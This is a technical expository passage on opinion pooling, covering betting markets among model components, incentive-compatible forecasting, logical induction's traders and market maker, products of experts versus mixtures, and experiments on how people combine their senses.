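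### Other utilities, other pools

Between these two markets lies a whole family. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study *isoelastic* utility, u(W) = (W^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η), where a larger η means more aversion to risk. A bettor of this kind always stakes the same fractions of its wealth at given prices. If all the components have the same η, the prices are

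c(x) = [V₁P₁(x)^(1/η) + … + VₙPₙ(x)^(1/η)]^η

where each Vᵢ depends on the component's wealth and on how well it agrees with the others. This is a *power mean*. At η = 1, the limit in which the utility becomes logarithmic, it is the linear pool, and as η grows it approaches the geometric pool.

In the weather example, a bet on dry weather has a price of 0.10 at η = 1, 0.120 at η = 2 and 0.129 at η = 3. The concert ticket is worth buying if the probability of dry weather is above 0.125. So whether the reasoner buys it depends on how much its components dislike risk, even though their beliefs about the weather stay the same.

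Components that are indifferent to risk produce stranger prices. If two of them have equal budgets and assign a claim probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the claim's price settles at 0.6, so the less confident component alone determines it. Eisenberg and Gale themselves called this pathological.

A market can even produce the multiplicative pool. The bettors described so far keep their own beliefs whatever the prices are. Storkey also considers "niche" bettors, who accept the market price except where they have a special opinion, and so multiply each price by a factor of their own. If they have exponential utility and trade with one bettor who has a direct opinion P₀, the prices are proportional to P₀(x) times all their factors. This is the multiplicative pool if P₀ is the shared prior and each factor is a component's ratio of posterior to prior. An odd side effect is that each component counts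 its own factor twice in its belief. In the weather example, the price of rain is 0.471, as it should be, but A multiplies that price by its own factor again and gives rain a probability of 0.88.

A market therefore doesn't settle which pool is right, because the pool it produces depends on the bettors' attitude to risk and on whether they learn from prices. Economists can try to measure a person's attitude to risk, but the designer of an artificial reasoner has to choose one for each component. So the designer needs some other reason to prefer one pool, and could then calculate that pool directly, without a market.

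### Decision trees that trade

One such reason is performance. Storkey and colleagues tested markets on seven standard classification problems, such as recognizing letters, vehicles and sonar echoes. They started from a *random forest*, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and made each of its 20 trees a bettor. They gave each bettor a different η, drawn at random from values above 1, so all were more risk-averse than Kelly bettors. They trained on two thirds of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated every test 30 times.

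The market gave the correct answers higher probabilities than the ordinary forest did on all seven problems. Its total log loss on the test cases was lower by 190 on the letters, 30 on a waveform problem, 21 on an image problem and between 1.1 and 7.9 on the other four. There were about 1,070 test letters, so the market gave the right letter roughly 20% more probability on a typical case. A market built from neural networks did better than the market of trees on three problems and worse on the other four.

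The ordinary forest is equivalent to a market of Kelly bettors with equal wealth, since both take a plain average. Letting the Kelly bettors' wealth change during training improved their predictions, but switching to more risk-averse bettors helped more on the letters. On the waveform problem, the mixed market did about as well as the best single η chosen with hindsight. This is evidence for pools nearer the geometric end when the components are imperfect models trained on the same data, but it is weaker evidence when the components are true rivals.

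The designer can also choose between Bayesian model averaging and a search for a good mixture by changing when the bets pay out. If the trees bet on one training case at a time and collect their winnings before the next, Kelly bettors' wealth follows Bayes' rule and tends to end up with a single tree. Storkey and colleagues instead had each tree divide its money equally among all the training cases and bet on them at once. For Kelly bettors, this is one step of a standard method for finding the best mixture.

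### Does betting keep components honest?

Ngo argued in 2025 for a market on different grounds. In active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats the brain as a hierarchy of predictions, the usual way to combine conflicting predictions is a *precision-weighted average*, which gives more weight to more confident components. Ngo objects that a component could gain by anticipating what the others will report and misreporting its own prediction accordingly. In a market, a component earns money by buying shares it thinks are underpriced and selling those it thinks are overpriced. It can also specialize in the questions it knows best, or profit from inconsistencies between prices, as the traders in a logical inductor do.

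Strategic reports can distort an average. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) considers two people who want the same thing but disagree about a yes/no question. Their group averages their reports and divides its money between the two outcomes in proportion to the result. Suppose they believe 0.3 and 0.8. The second wants the average to be 0.8 and so reports 1, and the first responds by reporting 0. The average is then 0.5, where honest reports would give 0.55. If they believe 0.6 and 0.9, they report 0.2 and 1, and the average is 0.6 instead of 0.75.

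That is also the price that two risk-neutral bettors with those beliefs would produce. Chambers and colleagues prove that the average and the market price match in general when such bettors have equal budgets. So a market among them would be no better here than an average of exaggerated reports. A market also wouldn't remove the motive to exaggerate, since a component that cares about what the whole does might accept a loss on its bets to move the price.

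Other components might care about their own future weight. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that whether such components should report honestly then depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a component loses weight in proportion to the distance between its report and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If it believes the event has a probability of 0.49, it keeps the most weight on average by reporting 0. If a second component is certain of the event and reports 1, the two reports average 0.5, although the components' actual beliefs average 0.745. If the penalty is the square of the distance, each component keeps the most weight on average by reporting what it believes.

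Squaring is not enough to make a component report honestly if it cares about its share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three or more components, in which one believes 0.5 and the rest report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the first has kept becomes a larger share of the total. The first component therefore gains by reporting more than 0.5. The paper fixes this by multiplying each weight by 1 − η(own loss − average loss), where η is now a small step size and the average uses the current weights. A component then maximizes its expected weight in the next round by reporting honestly, and a weighted average of the reports still does nearly as well as the best component in the long run.

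Components are dishonest because of how the reasoner rewards them, not because it averages their probabilities, and it can correct the rewards while still averaging. Ngo could fairly reply that the correction is itself a kind of bet, because Freeman and colleagues derived it from a betting scheme in which each component stakes a fraction of its weight on its own accuracy.

Markets have a similar weakness. The derivations of both pools assume that each bettor takes the prices as given, which is reasonable in a crowd but not in a mind with two components. Suppose two Kelly bettors each own half the money, and the first gives a claim a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If both bet honestly, the price is 0.5. But the first bettor's own bets raise the price it has to pay, so if the second still bets honestly, the first maximizes its expected log wealth by betting as if it believed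 0.6, which makes the price 0.4.

An automated market maker avoids part of this problem by trading with the components one at a time under a fixed formula. But Chakraborty and Das, in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, find a conflict between honest reporting and pooling. A risk-neutral component that considers only its current trade reveals its belief by moving the price all the way to it, but the price then reflects only the last component to trade. A risk-averse component moves the price only part of the way. For example, if it assigns an event a probability of 0.8, it might move the price from 0.5 to 0.67. The price then combines several opinions, but no component has revealed exactly what it believes.

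Some of Ngo's readers raised broader objections. One was that an agent doesn't need to be built as a coalition, because it could decide which other agents or computations to listen to and act as their coalition would have wanted. Another was that bets have no clear payout on questions that no observation will ever settle, such as which values to adopt. Ngo accepts this for values and proposes voting on them instead. A third was that agents who bargain well would merge into a single agent with one set of goals, a claim related to Andrew Critch's work on how influence shifts between merged agents.

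It is also unclear whether the parts of one mind have incentives. The outputs of a neural network in an ensemble depend on its training and inputs, and a designer can read them directly. The network doesn't work out how its forecast will affect its future weight. For components like this, "wealth" is another name for a weight, and Kelly betting is a way of describing Bayes' rule.

Incentives can matter even if no component plans anything, as long as the designer selects or trains components for influence. Suppose a rule penalizes the distance between report and truth, and the components report on a series of events that each happen 49% of the time. A component that always reports 0.49 has an average penalty of 0.4998, while one that always reports 0 has an average penalty of 0.49. If the designer keeps copying the components with the most weight, the second kind will eventually replace the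 first, and the reasoner will treat events that happen almost half the time as impossible.

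## How logical induction combines its traders

Each bettor in the markets described so far has a complete probability distribution. For mathematical questions, no program can compute one that also respects logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market whose traders don't need a complete distribution. A trader may be right about a single pattern and have no view on anything else, and the market prices still come to obey the rules of probability.

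### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who knows the definition of π may still be unsure whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. This is *logical uncertainty*, which can be resolved by calculation but not by observation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it, because if claim A implies claim B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any claim implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A reasoner that obeys the rules of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

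Components that obey these rules give every theorem a probability of 1, and so does any linear, geometric or multiplicative pool of them, so pooling can't restore uncertainty about theorems.

No computer could run such components, because no program can calculate a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. With such a program, one could go through the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, always choosing one that still has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. The result would be a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which no program can produce, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. At best, a program can make a series of guesses that approach a coherent distribution, but it can never show how close they are.

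The standard rules can pool probabilities from components that make logical mistakes, but they don't correct those mistakes. If every component gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6, the average for each is also 0.6.

### Traders and exploitation

Logical induction starts with a *deductive process*, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence. The share is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its price serves as a probability.

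A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a function that takes all the prices up to and including that day's and returns a set of orders:

T = s₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + sₖ(φₖ − pₖ)

Here φⱼ is the eventual value of one share in sentence j, pⱼ is its price today, and sⱼ is the number of shares the trader buys (negative if it sells). Each sⱼ depends on the prices. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

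One simple trader uses only the fact that a sentence φ is equivalent to "not not φ". If the price of φ is 0.55 and the price of "not not φ" is 0.60, it buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ". It does not estimate how likely φ is to be true.

The orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might mean "my price today is below 0.50". If its price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and worth buying; otherwise it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would want to trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must place no order at some price in between.

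The definition of exploitation uses *worlds*, which are assignments of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the net value, in world W, of everything a trader has bought and sold by day n at the actual prices. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

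has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits, relative to the given deductive process.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst plausible loss is 4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, its profit grows by 0.50 a day without limit, so it exploits the prices.

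A trader can also exploit the prices of sentences that are never settled. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the list includes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

This demand is weaker than the traditional one, which requires that no set of bets guarantee the reasoner a loss. Anyone who knew a theorem the reasoner didn't could construct such a set, so only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet the traditional demand.

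### Finding the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and many of them risk large losses, so the construction first gives each trader a budget. A subroutine scales down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. If the trader has already lost that much in some plausible world, the subroutine stops its trading. A trader that never comes close to its limit trades as before. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so it still exploits them if its budget is large enough.

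A second subroutine, the *trading firm*, combines the budgeted traders into one. It can number the traders, let trader k start on day k, and make a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b. It then multiplies each copy's orders by 2^−(k + b) and adds up all the orders. The firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k + b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any efficient trader exploits the prices, one of its copies gains without limit while all the other copies in the firm lose at most 2 in total, so the firm exploits the prices too. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm can't exploit.

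That is the job of the *market maker*, which can calculate what the firm would order at any prices. Imagine that it adjusts a list of prices by this rule:

new price of φ = old price of φ + the firm's order for φ

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. The firm's orders are continuous and involve only finitely many sentences on any one day. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm orders nothing, except perhaps to buy at a price of 1 or sell at a price of 0, and neither can make a profit in any world.

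A program may not be able to find the fixed point exactly, so the market maker searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2 to the power −n in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1. The firm therefore can't exploit the prices, and neither can any efficient trader.

With simple traders, this can produce a standard pool. Suppose one trader orders 3 × (0.9 − p) shares of a sentence when its price is p, and another orders 0.5 − p shares. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.8, which is the linear pool of 0.9 and 0.5 with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. But most traders respond to prices in more complicated ways, and many respond to several prices at once, so the result generally isn't a standard pool.

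### Partial opinions and local weights

A trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest, but a component of an ordinary pool has to give a probability for everything, which can be a handicap. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) discusses a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn this simple pattern. For some such sequences, its probability for the correct even-numbered bit keeps falling well below 1.

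Kusum fixes this by giving the hypotheses access to the mixture's own forecasts through a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. One hypothesis can then apply the rule to the even-numbered bits and copy the mixture's forecasts for the others. The linear pool can therefore learn from partial opinions if its components have access to the pooled forecast. Traders in a logical inductor always have that access through the prices.

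A trader's closest equivalent to a weight is the amount it can stake, which depends on its budget, its share of the firm and its past gains. Unlike a weight in a linear pool, a trader's influence can vary from sentence to sentence. Laura, who advises the central bank on the labour market, could bet heavily on that subject and leave real estate to Ray. This division can make prices inconsistent, but other traders then remove the inconsistencies by trading on them for profit.

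A component of a geometric pool can veto a sentence forever by giving it a probability of zero, but a single trader in logical induction cannot. Suppose neither φ nor its negation is provable, and other traders keep pushing the price of φ down. A bargain hunter with 1 to spend could buy one share for at most 0.50 when the price falls below a half, another for at most 0.25 when it falls below a quarter, and so on. If the price fell to zero, this trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth 1 in some plausible world. The price must therefore settle above zero.

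### When the prices become coherent

In the limit, a logical inductor's prices form a coherent probability distribution over the worlds that are consistent with the axioms. For sentences that can be proved or disproved, this is a fairly weak guarantee, because a program that priced every sentence at 0 until a proof was found, and at 1 afterward, would also end up with the right answers.

The more useful theorems concern sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Let sentence n be the claim that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program would prove each sentence, but that might take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of sentence n on day n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned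 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

The prices also come to reflect frequencies. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in certain distant digits of π, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.10 and stays near that value until a calculation settles the claim.

A similar theorem covers sets of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as "the output on input n is 0" and the corresponding sentences for 1 and 2. The sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet tell which output is correct.

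The proof describes a trader that would profit if the sum stayed away from 1 infinitely often. If the three prices are 0.40 each, the trader sells one share of each sentence and receives 1.20 in total. It then waits until exactly one of the three sentences is true in every plausible world. The shares it sold then cost it 1, leaving a profit of 0.20. If the sum is too low, the trader buys one share of each instead.

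The waiting limits the trader's possible losses. Before the deductive process has established how the sentences are related, all three might be true in some plausible world, and the trader would owe 3. Because it finishes one deal before starting another, it never risks more than one such loss. If the sum were above 1.10 or below 0.90 infinitely often, the trader could profit by at least 0.10 infinitely many times and so exploit the prices. The same argument works for any other fixed gap, so the sum must approach 1. The full proof replaces this trader's sudden decisions with continuous ones.

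A linear pool's probabilities add up to 1 from the beginning, but only because each component's probabilities already do. In a logical inductor, no component needs coherent beliefs, and the inductor's probabilities become coherent because traders profit from incoherence.

### Conditioning the prices

A logical inductor doesn't use Bayes' rule when a new proof appears. The proof rules out some worlds, which changes how much the traders can stake, and the traders change their orders. But a reasoner can still condition the prices on a sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ on day n as

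Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) ÷ Pₙ(ψ)

if the numerator is smaller than the denominator, and 1 otherwise. They need this cap because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 on day 17 and ψ has a price of only 0.01, the ratio would be 12.

Despite such errors, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. This is also true if the reasoner conditions on one more sentence each day, as long as an efficient program can generate the sentences. A reasoner could therefore start with no axioms and condition on those of Peano arithmetic.

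This resembles commuting with updating but is weaker. After conditioning on ψ, it is still true that no efficient trader can exploit the prices, but they may differ from the prices the algorithm would have produced if ψ had been an axiom from the start. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can give different probabilities to sentences the axioms leave open.

### Averaging two logical inductors

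Sam Eisenstat asked whether an average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant answered no in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*.

The counterexample uses sentences that refer to their own prices. Sentence n is true if the first inductor's price for it on day n is below 0.50, and false otherwise. That price approaches 0.50 as n grows, because traders could profit from a lasting gap on either side. An efficient trader can't use the tiny differences that determine whether the price ends up just above or just below 0.50, because its orders change only gradually with the price.

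The second inductor gives its traders far more computing time, enough to calculate the first inductor's prices exactly. It is still a logical inductor because its traders include all the efficient ones. Its price for sentence n on day n approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

The even average of the two is therefore close to 3/4 for true sentences and close to 1/4 for false ones, so an efficient trader can tell from that price whether a sentence is true. It buys a share when the price is near 3/4 or sells one when the price is near 1/4, then waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence. It makes about 0.25 each time and can repeat this without limit.

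Giving the stronger inductor more weight reduces the trader's gain but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.9 on the stronger inductor, the prices approach 0.95 and 0.05, and the trader still makes about 0.05 a round. A linear pool with fixed weights therefore keeps mixing error into an answer that one of its components has learned. Reweighting by Bayes' rule would solve the problem for these sentences, because the weaker inductor's weight relative to the stronger one's roughly halves each time the deductive process settles one. But this doesn't prove that a reweighted average of logical inductors is always a logical inductor.

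The example depends on the difference in power. A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether averages would still be logical inductors if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices.

An even geometric pool does well on these sentences, so the counterexample leaves open whether geometric pooling works. If the stronger inductor assigns a true sentence probability 0.9999 and the weaker one assigns it 0.5, the pooled probability is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the stronger inductor becomes more certain.

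But a geometric pool that compares each sentence only with its own negation can fail in another way. Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, but the axioms don't determine which. Two inductors settle permanently on the probabilities from the weather example, one on 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other on 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The pooled prices are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so a trader could buy one share of each for a total of 0.90, and the three together would certainly be worth 1. Pooling over complete worlds would avoid this, but there are infinitely many of them, and no program can always tell which ones are consistent.

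### Can every logical inductor be a market?

One logical induction algorithm works like a market, but that doesn't show that every logical inductor does. John Wentworth argues in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that any inexploitable prices can at least be represented as market prices.

If a trader T can't exploit a sequence of prices, those prices are equilibrium prices for a market that contains T and a second trader M that always places the opposite orders (M = −T). This is because every purchase at those prices has a matching sale.

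Without budgets, this would work for any prices. With a finite budget, M would eventually run out of money if T could exploit the prices, because every gain for T is a loss for M. If T can't exploit them, its gains have an upper limit, so a large enough finite budget can cover M's losses. Wentworth extends the argument to all efficient traders at once by keeping their total budget finite and letting M take the other side of their combined orders.

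A commenter pointed out that the market in the original construction instead has one large trader, the firm, and a market maker that sets prices the firm can't exploit, with no trader on the other side. The commenter added that a two-sided market is still possible, because the opposite of any efficient trader is also an efficient trader.

This is a market only in a weak sense, because M places whatever orders produce the given prices, and those orders needn't reflect any beliefs or goals of its own. The theorem doesn't show that a reasoner with inexploitable prices contains traders, and Wentworth notes that simulating a market isn't the only way to implement such a reasoner. The theorem also doesn't favor one pool over another, because the balancing trader can be chosen to fit any logical inductor's prices.

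### The cost of waiting

The algorithm is far too slow to use, because the market maker searches for prices by brute force and the firm has to include more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical" and add that it doesn't decide which questions are worth the computing time. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they also call the way it updates its beliefs "not very transparent".

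Even a fast logical inductor could have badly wrong prices on the day a reasoner needs them. If someone changed every price to 0 on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because mistakes on finitely many days can't give a trader unlimited gains. The theorems about patterns also put no useful limit on how long the prices take to learn a pattern, so a reasoner that has to act today has no guarantee that today's prices are reasonable. By contrast, the linear pool's bound on log loss applies after any number of predictions.

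A logical inductor's record can also look poor even when its prices are sensible. Suppose one unpredictable digit of π determines whether the next ten sentences are all true or all false, another does the same for the next hundred, another for the next thousand, and so on. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence, but after a long run of true ones it looks much too low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error returns to near zero infinitely often, and that it stays there if the reasoner learns the earlier answers soon enough.

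Mercier and colleagues object to guarantees that apply only in the limit, although they don't discuss logical induction. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve. If a program approaches the right probability at an unknown rate, "a miss here is as good as a mile". This objection is fair against using a logical inductor's limiting prices. It is weaker against the daily prices, because a program can calculate them exactly. They also come to fit many patterns long before those patterns are proved, though again at an unknown rate.

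*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Mercier and colleagues are still looking for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing every theorem in advance. They suggest starting with the modest requirement that a reasoner should be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B".

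Kusum gives a firmer guarantee for a simpler task, in which the reasoner predicts a sequence of bits and sees each one before forecasting the next. Suppose a program K bits long calculates a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next bit, and the true probabilities always stay within these limits. The reasoner's forecasts may fall outside them, but over the whole sequence the squares of the distances add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 × (K + C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the program. However, the reasoner needs a reflective oracle, which a program can only approximate in the limit.

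## Is a component a rival hypothesis or a holder of part of the evidence?

The arguments for averaging and for multiplying assume different kinds of component. Components that are *rival hypotheses* all describe the same thing and at most one of them is right, which calls for a mixture (another name for a linear pool). The two models of the river are rivals, because floods either come at random or follow heavy snow. Components that are *partial experts*, such as a module that reads satellite images and one that reads barometers, each have information that the others lack. They can all be right at once, and the truth has to fit all of their information, which calls for a product.

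### Products and mixtures

Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed building statistical models by multiplying simpler ones and rescaling:

P(x) = P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x) ÷ Z

This is the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior. It would generate an example differently from a mixture, which picks one component at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes an example from it. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) explains that in a product, every component generates an example independently, and they all start again until their examples match.

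Suppose the centre of a storm lies in one square of a four-by-four map grid. One component tracks the storm's east-west position. It gives the second column a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05, and it treats the four rows as equally likely. The other component tracks the north-south position and favours the third row in the same way. Both give the square where that column and row cross a probability of 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.21, and neither gives any square a higher probability.

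A mixture also gives that square 0.21, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The product gives it 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. If each component drew a square at random from its own distribution, the two would match once in 16 tries on average, and 72% of those matches would be on the crossing. An equal-weight geometric pool gives it 0.34, because its weights of one half weaken both constraints.

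Hinton gives the example of a face, whose shape, pose, expression and lighting take about 35 numbers to specify. People can perceive all of this precisely. A mixture can't be sharper than its components, and they would need to be broad enough to cover the whole range of faces. In a product, each component could determine a few of the numbers and leave the rest open.

The same sharpness makes a product dangerous when the components are rival hypotheses. If one model places the temperature within a degree or so of 10 and another places it within a degree or so of 20, their product has a narrow peak at 15, where both models assign almost no probability. A mixture of the two keeps the peaks at 10 and 20.

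Hinton's experts also differ from components that already have opinions, because Hinton trains the experts together. The training raises each expert's probability for real data and lowers it for examples that the whole product would generate. An expert can therefore assign high probability to nonsense that other experts rule out. Hinton also tried training the experts separately first. This requires raising their distributions to fractional powers before multiplying them, and in simulations the product was then far more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. So these models' success is not evidence that multiplying ready-made opinions works well.

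Hinton fitted a product of 15 experts to points that formed tight clusters on a grid, with one cluster missing. The model represented each cluster as the intersection of two experts. It also generated points in the empty position, which assumes that this row and column can occur together. If rows and columns vary independently and the gap is an accident, the model has correctly predicted an unseen case. If something prevents that combination, the model has made a mistake that a mixture with one component for each cluster would avoid.

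### Telling them apart

A designer can start by asking whether both components could be right. Suppose A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.1. Both can be right if each probability summarizes different evidence, since it could rain on 80% of days with a satellite image like A's and on 10% of days with readings like B's. At most one can be right if each is meant to be the correct probability given everything the reasoner knows.

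Another test is whether learning one component's evidence should change the other's opinion. Dietrich and List distinguish between disagreements that come from different information and those that come from different interpretations of the same information. The two river models have already seen the same records, so showing one the other's data changes nothing. If B would revise its forecast after seeing A's satellite image, then A has evidence that B lacks. A designer can sometimes run this test directly by copying one module's input into the other. But a module that can't process images will ignore even an informative one, so the test depends on how the module should respond, not on how it does. If the evidence should make no difference, multiplying is wrong, but either the linear or the geometric pool could still be appropriate.

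Dietrich and List turn the same idea into an axiom, *individualwise Bayesianity*. It says that if one component privately receives new evidence, the pooled result should be the same as if the components had pooled first and the whole had then received that evidence. For example, suppose two components each give snow a probability of 0.5. The first then sees evidence that favours snow by 3 to 1 and moves to 0.75. The whole should also move to 0.75. The multiplicative pool gives this result, while equal-weight linear and geometric pools give 0.625 and 0.634. Dietrich and List prove that the only rules that always satisfy the axiom are those that multiply the components' probabilities together, perhaps with a fixed correction factor. The axiom is reasonable for partial experts, whose evidence is separate, but not for components that all receive the same evidence.

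Another test is whether random examples drawn from the component alone would look like whole outcomes or would only satisfy one constraint. The snow model of the river would produce plausible flood records. Hinton imagines one expert on sentences that only makes tenses agree, and another that only makes subjects agree with their verbs. Alone, each would produce gibberish that obeys one rule of grammar. A mixture of such experts would produce sentences that each obey one rule and probably break the others, while a product would favour sentences that obey them all.

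The smallest experts of this kind are the hidden units of a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, an early type of neural network. When a unit is off, it assigns each pixel of an image equal odds of being on or off, so it has no effect on the product. When the unit is on, it raises the odds that some pixels are on and lowers the odds for others.

Laura and Ray, the central bank's advisers, show why partial experts need to be able to give a neutral report when they have no information. Both could be right about their own sectors, but multiplying their reports doesn't work because each also has a firm opinion about the other's sector. In each sector, one gives limited damage a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, which cancel out to 0.5. If each had reported 0.5 outside their own sector, the product would give limited damage a probability of 0.9 in each sector and 0.81 in both. A linear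 pool of the same reports would give only 0.7 in each sector.

### Sight, touch and sound

Psychologists have studied how people combine their senses, which can behave like partial experts or like rivals. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked how people judge the height of an object that they both see and feel. Suppose each sense gives an estimate with independent, bell-shaped errors, and the prior is flat. Bayes' rule then multiplies two bell curves, one centred on the visual estimate v with variance σᵥ² and one centred on the touch estimate t with variance σₜ². The result is another bell curve, with

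centre = (v ÷ σᵥ² + t ÷ σₜ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σᵥ² + 1 ÷ σₜ²)

variance = σᵥ²σₜ² ÷ (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

The product of the two distributions is centred on a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the more reliable sense. This is the precision-weighted average used in active inference. It resembles a linear pool, but a linear pool averages the distributions instead of multiplying them. If the senses are equally reliable, the product has half the variance of either distribution, whereas averaging the distributions would never reduce the variance.

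Ernst and Banks asked four people to compare the heights of pairs of ridges about 55 mm tall. The participants saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it with a finger and thumb through devices that simulated a solid object. The researchers made the visual image less reliable by adding one of four levels of noise. They first tested each sense separately. People could detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch, while by sight they could detect a difference of 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise.

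From these figures, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise. It also predicts that people using both senses will detect differences of about 3.6% and 7.8% in those two cases, which is better than with either sense alone. To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. Both the weights and the detectable differences were close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was there.

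The brain may not need to calculate these weights. Ernst and Banks suggest that each sense has a population of neurons, each of which responds most strongly to a different height. Multiplying the two patterns of response point by point would automatically favour the sense with the sharper pattern.

Later experiments fit the theory less well. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, asked 36 people to locate sights and sounds. Combining the senses reduced the variance as predicted, but people gave vision more weight than the formula does. Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, found a smaller gain in precision than the formula predicts, for both location and the rate of flashes and sounds.

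*Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task* (2014) tested how well people judge their direction of movement using sight and the sense of balance. Nobody did significantly better with both senses than with the better one alone. But participants could answer whenever they liked, and a quick answer uses less evidence, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they combined the senses badly. Overall, the evidence that people combine their senses is much stronger than the evidence that they always use the ideal weights.

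Multiplying is also appropriate only if the two senses are measuring the same object. In the ridge experiment, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than about 11%, and nobody noticed the conflict. Ernst and Banks warned that people might discount one sense if the difference were larger.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied such conflicts with a version of the ventriloquist's illusion, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. Nineteen people saw a brief image and heard a burst of noise at the same moment, each from one of five positions spread over 20 degrees. They pressed buttons to report where they had seen the image and heard the noise.

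Körding and colleagues compared the answers with those of an ideal observer who considers two possibilities. Assuming the image and noise have a common cause, the observer multiplies the two bell curves. Assuming they have separate causes, it estimates each position from one sense alone. It then averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is true. A large gap between image and noise makes a common cause less probable, so vision has less influence on where the noise seems to come from.

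This model, with four adjustable numbers, explained 97% of the variance in 250 average response frequencies. When Körding and colleagues fitted it to half the data, it explained 96% of the variance in the other half. They also fitted it and simpler models to each person separately and compared their log-likelihoods (the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's answers). On average, a model that always combined the senses scored 311 lower than this one, and a model that never combined them scored 25 lower. The fitted prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28.

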